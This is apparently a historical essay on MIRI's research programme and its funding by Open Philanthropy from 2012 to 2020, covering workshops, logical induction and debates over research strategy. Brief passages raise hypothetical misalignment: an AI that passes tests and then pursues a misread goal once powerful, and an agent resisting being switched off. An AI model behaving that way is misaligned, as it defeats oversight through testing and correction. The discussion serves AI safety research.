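The mathematical programme started before the Singularity Institute changed its name. For a week in November 2012, the institute brought together Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász of Google and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. They were mainly testing how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, but they also found a way to partly avoid a limit proved by the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. Their logic assigns probabilities to statements and can describe those probabilities almost exactly. Yudkowsky later gave this result as an example of what might overcome the Löbian obstacle.

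Five more workshops followed in 2013, which Muehlhauser assessed in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*:

| Workshop | Size and length | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 people, three weeks, though only five stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three, including the probabilistic logic and the Löbian obstacle |
| July | 8 people, one week | Self-reference and reasoning about logic with limited knowledge | Less progress per day than in April |
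| September | 11 people, one week | Decision theory | New test problems and some progress on earlier ideas |
| November, at Oxford | 11 people, one week | As in July | Ideas that fed into the December workshop |
| December | 13 people, one week | As in July | Seven short technical reports |

The third problem from April was how computer programs might cooperate, and Löb's theorem helped with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors studied players that are programs able to read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of it cooperate rather than wait for each other for ever. If they could prove that both cooperate, both would cooperate, and by Löb's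 theorem this is enough to guarantee that the proof exists.

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. He acknowledged that this was a low bar, because MIRI had not previously focused on publishing such work. He thought Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012, but most of that work was unpublished, so outsiders could not check the claim.

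The workshops also exposed weaknesses in the case for mathematics. Of the 35 researchers who took part, 15 had PhDs and only three were faculty at assistant professor level or above. They did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. He found that people made more progress when they thought of a problem as part of Friendly AI than when they just found it interesting, which weakened the argument that a mathematician did not need to share MIRI's concerns. The most common complaint he heard from leading researchers was that the work was not formal or clear enough.

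### The October 2013 meeting

Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what the strategy was. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) published the transcript with a list of disagreements that all five participants had approved.

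Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention. This puzzled Muehlhauser, who saw engaging academics as a large part of his job and suspected that he and Karnofsky disagreed only about which ones to approach. Yudkowsky thought that people who proposed ways to make AI friendly rarely tried to break their own ideas, the way computer security experts do, so MIRI had to solve 50% or even 80% of a problem before handing it to anyone else. Amodei replied that a good description in plain English would be enough. Karnofsky thought that academics would become properly critical once they took the subject seriously. He also thought the subject was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and needed to become a field like string theory.

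The second dispute was about proof and testing. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to reach human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only while conditions stayed the same. He imagined an AI that makes people smile, and at first can do this only by making them happy. It passes 10,000 tests, but once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found such a badly designed AI implausible, but Yudkowsky said that it could understand the world perfectly well and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

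He wanted something like proof for the part of an AI that changes its own code, because the risk of error adds up over many changes. If each change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake, a system would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. He considered logic a poor fit for the outside world and did not want to prove theorems about it. Muehlhauser compared the approach to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine proofs, tests and backup hardware.

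The critics also questioned whether developers had to build in safety from the start. Steinhardt saw a trade-off in which more technical work on safety would let developers add it later. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build with no thought of safety. Yudkowsky was happy to put such a system into a Friendly AI if people understood its learning method and it made no decisions. He objected to taking a complete system and trying to add a safe overall design afterwards. They therefore disagreed less than it had seemed, at least about individual parts. Karnofsky still preferred to leave the hardest questions until better AI tools could help with them, while Yudkowsky feared there would be no time.

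Steinhardt had a better sense than Yudkowsky of where AI was going. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around", and they later became the basis of the leading systems. But it is hard to understand how these networks work internally, which was one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for distrusting tests of behaviour.

The new strategy had not persuaded Karnofsky by then, but it had given him something more specific to argue about, and he kept talking to MIRI. They met again in January 2014, and MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) lists three earlier published conversations.

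### The technical agenda and the results of 2014

Steinhardt also spoke to Muehlhauser that January, in a conversation published by MIRI (2014). He thought MIRI's culture and way of communicating put researchers off more than its unfamiliar ideas did. He would have started with badly engineered software and the growing use of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but said some people were not excited by the approach.

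By the middle of the year he was more confident. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) he wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its strategy and should now expand, with more research, more researchers and more money. He pointed to progress on many problems, and to reports that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical work they could do. The progress showed that people could solve some of the problems MIRI had chosen, but not that the solutions would make AI safer. Newcomers had struggled to contribute at workshops, a difficulty not foreseen in the 2013 strategy, so MIRI would run research workshops mostly for experienced people and offer the others tutorials.

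MIRI answered the AI researchers' question with an overview, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and supporting papers that continued to come out into 2015. The overview covered how an agent should reason about a world that includes itself, make decisions, handle logical uncertainty and trust its successors. This work later became known as agent foundations. The agenda also covered how an AI could learn human values and how to build one that would let people correct it. Yudkowsky had raised a version of the correction problem in October 2013, when he asked for an agent with no incentive to stop someone from switching it off.

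The title referred to "aligning" AI instead of making it "friendly". One reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* that claims about AI now seemed more plausible, partly because MIRI was communicating better. To this reader, the old talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" machines had sounded silly.

In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, up from 10 mostly very short ones in 2013. Soares and the mathematician Benja Fallenstein had joined as research fellows in April 2014 and LaVictoire had arrived in March 2015, which raised the number of full-time technical researchers from one to four. A new programme, MIRIx, supported 14 independent study groups around the world. Muehlhauser wrote that the research programme had still grown less than he wanted, mainly because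 MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting projects.

MIRI also missed its fundraising target, raising $1,237,557 of the $1.7 million it had sought, but Muehlhauser thought it had been right to put recruiting first. About $250,000 came from the Thiel Foundation. The year before, Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had not donated previously, had given about $525,000, which let the research programme grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned. Individual donors and their foundations were paying for the mathematics well before Open Philanthropy made its first grant.

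## The handover to Soares and the Open Philanthropy grants

Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, and he joined as a research fellow in April 2014. Over the following year he wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers, six of them for the technical agenda, and put together a study guide for people who wanted to enter the field. On 1 June 2015 he became executive director.

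In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser wrote that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell. He had been reluctant to give up research when the board asked him to run the institute in 2011. He and the rest of the board unanimously supported Soares, citing qualities including his technical ability, work ethic and grasp of strategy. In *Introductions*, Soares mentioned leading a robotics team, managing two volunteer theatres and co-founding "a startup or two", but the directorship was his first professional leadership role. As in 2011, the institute had promoted a recently hired researcher with little management experience.

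Soares took over at a much better moment than Muehlhauser had. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. It was followed by an open letter and an accompanying document on research priorities, which cited MIRI's technical agenda extensively. MIRI had compiled that agenda for the conference. Because it had turned to mathematics, MIRI had something to offer AI researchers just as they became interested.

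### Soares's first plans

On 11 June Soares spent three hours answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) said that his first priority was to enlarge the research team. His promotion had taken him away from research, which left three people on the team, and a fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due in August. The three were running workshops, assessing recruits and attending conferences as well as doing research and writing it up.

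Soares expected the biggest change from Muehlhauser's time to be more contact with mainstream academics, though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have done the same. Journals had rejected several MIRI papers because of their "weird AI motivation", and Soares expected this to happen less often. He recalled that the term "AI alignment" had itself come from a mainstream researcher, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who suggested it when MIRI asked for advice.

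Muehlhauser had tried to teach Soares what he had learned from the institute's early mistakes. Soares referred readers to Karnofsky's 2012 essay for the mistakes themselves. The lessons he listed included handing routine work to software or other people, always tackling the biggest constraint first, and relying more on advice from people who had done something similar than on his own theories. He added that "it remains to be seen whether I actually learned them".

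Soares planned to judge MIRI partly by counting papers, conferences, collaborators and outsiders who produced technical results. He also wanted to track progress on the main problems, but admitted this was very hard to measure. Karnofsky had found the institute's targets too vague in 2012, and most of the new measures still counted activity.

Soares hoped that the next five years would produce a theory of how to build a Friendly AI given unlimited computing power, which nobody yet had. He said that even with such a computer he could not write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal he had chosen for its simplicity. He thought five years was wildly optimistic for the whole theory and would have been thrilled with progress on any part of it.

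One questioner asked how Soares knew that MIRI's work was neither irrelevant nor harmful, since it might help someone else build an unfriendly AI. Soares replied that almost every path led to an unfriendly AI by default. He argued that if MIRI's research sped up AI, it would mostly bring forward disasters that were coming anyway, while making a few good outcomes possible. He would rather have 10 years and systems built on a sound theory than 20 years and systems built from hacks with patches added at the end. This preference is reasonable only if the theory applies to the systems people actually build, and Open Philanthropy's advisers came to doubt that it would.

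### Muehlhauser's new employer

Open Philanthropy was then part of GiveWell, where it had begun in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. Muehlhauser called his new employer GiveWell, while Open Philanthropy later said he had joined Open Philanthropy in 2015. He eventually led its grants on AI governance and policy. MIRI's previous director was therefore on Open Philanthropy's staff when it first funded MIRI in 2016. When he left MIRI, he had promised to keep supporting it with money and advice.

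On the grant page, Open Philanthropy attributed the judgements mainly to Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI risk programme; and Karnofsky, its executive director. Muehlhauser was not among them or the four named technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also explained there that one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI, so it asked to review recent work, partly to avoid judging papers he had helped to write. Muehlhauser could still have influenced his colleagues informally, but the review was so critical that it is hard to see the grant as a favour.

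### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described going from a sceptic about funding work on AI risk to an advocate. He published it and a much longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, on 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced its first Open Philanthropy grant.

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed there must be experts on the dangers MIRI described. Hardly any endorsed its arguments, so he concluded that the rest probably had strong objections they were not bothering to explain. His best guess was that the objections concerned the difference between tools and agents.

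He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues were not interested in MIRI's questions or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, but they seemed to have no specific reasons for dismissing the risk. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of the subject in January 2014.

The response to *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind the most. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it a clearer and more careful version of what MIRI had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But it got a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference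 then convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the relevant people at MIRI.

Karnofsky also learned more about machine learning. He came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be very hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had disagreed with the institute on both points, among others.

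Karnofsky named as a lesser cause that MIRI had improved its operations and dealt with some of his complaints, especially about its lack of focus. MIRI had dropped the Summit and the rationality training to turn to mathematics, which probably helped its focus. But he did not mention any of MIRI's theorems as a reason for taking AI risk seriously. He also acknowledged that his social circle had played a small part, since he shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

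### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy spent a long time on MIRI's research, because a funder can decide that a problem matters without thinking highly of the people working on it. It asked for five results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether further hires would be worth funding. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The other was about how a computer system can reason about computations like its own.

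The four technical advisers reviewed the four papers, with two advisers on each. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach at the October 2013 meeting. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare views.

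Most reviewers thought the work was difficult enough to be real research but not impressive. The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

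The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading systems, so this case mattered most. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

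MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The prediction makes the poor reviews somewhat weaker evidence against the research. But funders had to judge the research somehow, and Open Philanthropy could not find a better test.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because of the reviews. It thought there was a case for anything between nothing and that amount, and settled on $500,000 for one year. This covered roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual spending of about $2 million. MIRI (2016) called the award the largest grant in its history and its second-largest single contribution.

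Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. Its assessment might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to make one, and even if MIRI's work was important, ordinary funders were unlikely to support it. MIRI might also attract more technical people to the field, and it had just started a second research programme closer to machine learning. Finally, MIRI's staff had spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some compensation.

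Other reasons for supporting MIRI were unrelated to the mathematics. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI had also helped to start CFAR and SPARC, two educational organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. MIRI did most of this work while it was still called the Singularity Institute.

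Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's odd and undiplomatic way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Only one staff member, the newly hired Taylor, had much practical experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant once, but was unlikely to keep doing so after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

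### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

The fifth result was logical induction, MIRI's answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows a set of axioms also knows everything that follows from them. The trillionth digit of pi either is or is not a 7, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. A person who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%. MIRI wanted a general rule for making such judgements and for improving them with more time to think.

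Its method treats probabilities as prices. Suppose the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 30%. A trader can then buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs, and the list eventually includes every possible trading strategy that runs reasonably fast. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. A separate program proves more theorems, which settles some of the bets.
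2. The algorithm adds more traders to its list and limits how much each can lose.
3. It works out what all of them together would buy or sell at any given set of prices.
4. It chooses prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, however the unsettled statements turn out. These prices are its new probabilities.

The paper proved that no trader on the list can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a fast program can identify that all statements of a certain kind are true, it can make money by buying tickets on them until their prices rise, so the algorithm learns to give these statements high probabilities, often long before anyone has proved them. If no fast program can find a pattern in some digits of pi, the algorithm settles on about 10% for each possible digit. It also learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its later judgements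 over its present ones, which is related to the question of how an AI could trust its successor.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the proofs show what it will eventually learn but give no useful limit on how long that takes. It advanced the theory of reasoning but did not provide a way to make an existing AI system safer.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained that it had received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work.

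Despite the one favourable review, the advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it would not normally have given a research group so much because of that review alone. But it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Karnofsky favoured what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. Such a funder can give more weight to one well-qualified enthusiast than to a lukewarm majority.

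The second reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field since 2016, so regardless of what MIRI had proved, it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The donors who had funded the mathematics from the start therefore helped make the larger grant possible.

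### Dewey's doubts

Earlier in 2017 Dewey had explained publicly why he remained doubtful. As he understood MIRI's argument, people who lacked a basic theory of how an AI should reason would make many mistakes in designing one, and even small mistakes could be disastrous. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone find or fix a problem in a real AI system. He considered AIXI close to what MIRI wanted, but it did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.

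Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of. This suited existing machine learning methods, and the system might not need to understand human values perfectly as long as it knew enough to check with people when unsure. AI companies have since made training on human feedback standard practice, but its wide use does not show that it will keep much more capable systems safe.

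If there was little other safety research, he thought there was about a 20% chance that MIRI's mathematics, once mature, would significantly help people build safe AI. Allowing for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%.

Soares answered that MIRI did not expect each theorem to prevent a particular failure. He argued that a system that reasons about the real world has to deal with logical uncertainty, and that its designers could direct it better if they understood how it did so. He compared early design mistakes to a decision about how the C programming language stores text, which seemed minor in the early 1970s but was still causing security problems decades later. Dewey was not sure how far he and MIRI disagreed about whether such theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He thought they might differ more over how well other kinds of safety research could work.

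Dewey wanted somebody to do the work even for a 10% chance, particularly since few others would. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth. Later that year, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support of MIRI.

### The larger grants of 2019 and 2020

For the next two grants, Open Philanthropy used a committee of staff and outside advisers, and averaged their votes to set the amount.

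| Award | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A compromise between nothing and $1.5 million a year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Half of MIRI's cautious estimate of what it could usefully spend |
| 2019 | $2,112,500, later raised to $2,652,500 | Two years | The committee's average |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The committee's average |

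The amounts first announced add up to $14,066,250. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to that year's grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, bringing the total to $14,606,250. It also gave MIRI $150,000 for a separate project to retrain people for AI safety work.

The grants overlapped, but each provided new money. MIRI (2019) expected about $2.31 million that year: the last $1.25 million from the 2017 grant and half of the new one. The other half arrived in 2020, along with the first money from the largest grant.

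MIRI (2020) at first reported that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then dropped its planned partnership with Delo, and other funders paid that share. The remaining $6,243,750 came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving. The 2020 grant and what remained of the 2019 grant were expected to cover roughly 60% of MIRI's budget for two years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had usually tried to provide less than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily.

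These last two grants provided about 70% of the money and are the hardest to connect to the research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* repeats this explanation for the 2020 grant. Newer work may have impressed the committee, but neither grant page mentions any.

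Open Philanthropy was also spending far more on AI risk in general. By March 2019 it had given over $110 million to the field, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Half of this was a single $55 million grant to Georgetown University for a new centre on security and emerging technology. MIRI had received about $6.5 million, or 6% of the total. Because Open Philanthropy had decided to support the whole field and had few established organisations to choose from, it would probably have given MIRI something even without MIRI's work on logical induction.

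The turn to research made MIRI easier to fund. Open Philanthropy wanted more technical people working on AI safety, and funding a conference organiser like the old Singularity Institute would have been a poor way to get them. The strongest evidence that the research itself helped is the 2017 funding increase, because Open Philanthropy listed the review of logical induction first among its reasons for it.

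### MIRI and its funder since 2020

In 2023 Soares became MIRI's president and Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive. MIRI has since made policy and public communication its main work. Soares had told questioners in June 2015 that policy and international coordination were among the most neglected ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" in its *AI Program Update* (2025), and is now called Coefficient Giving.
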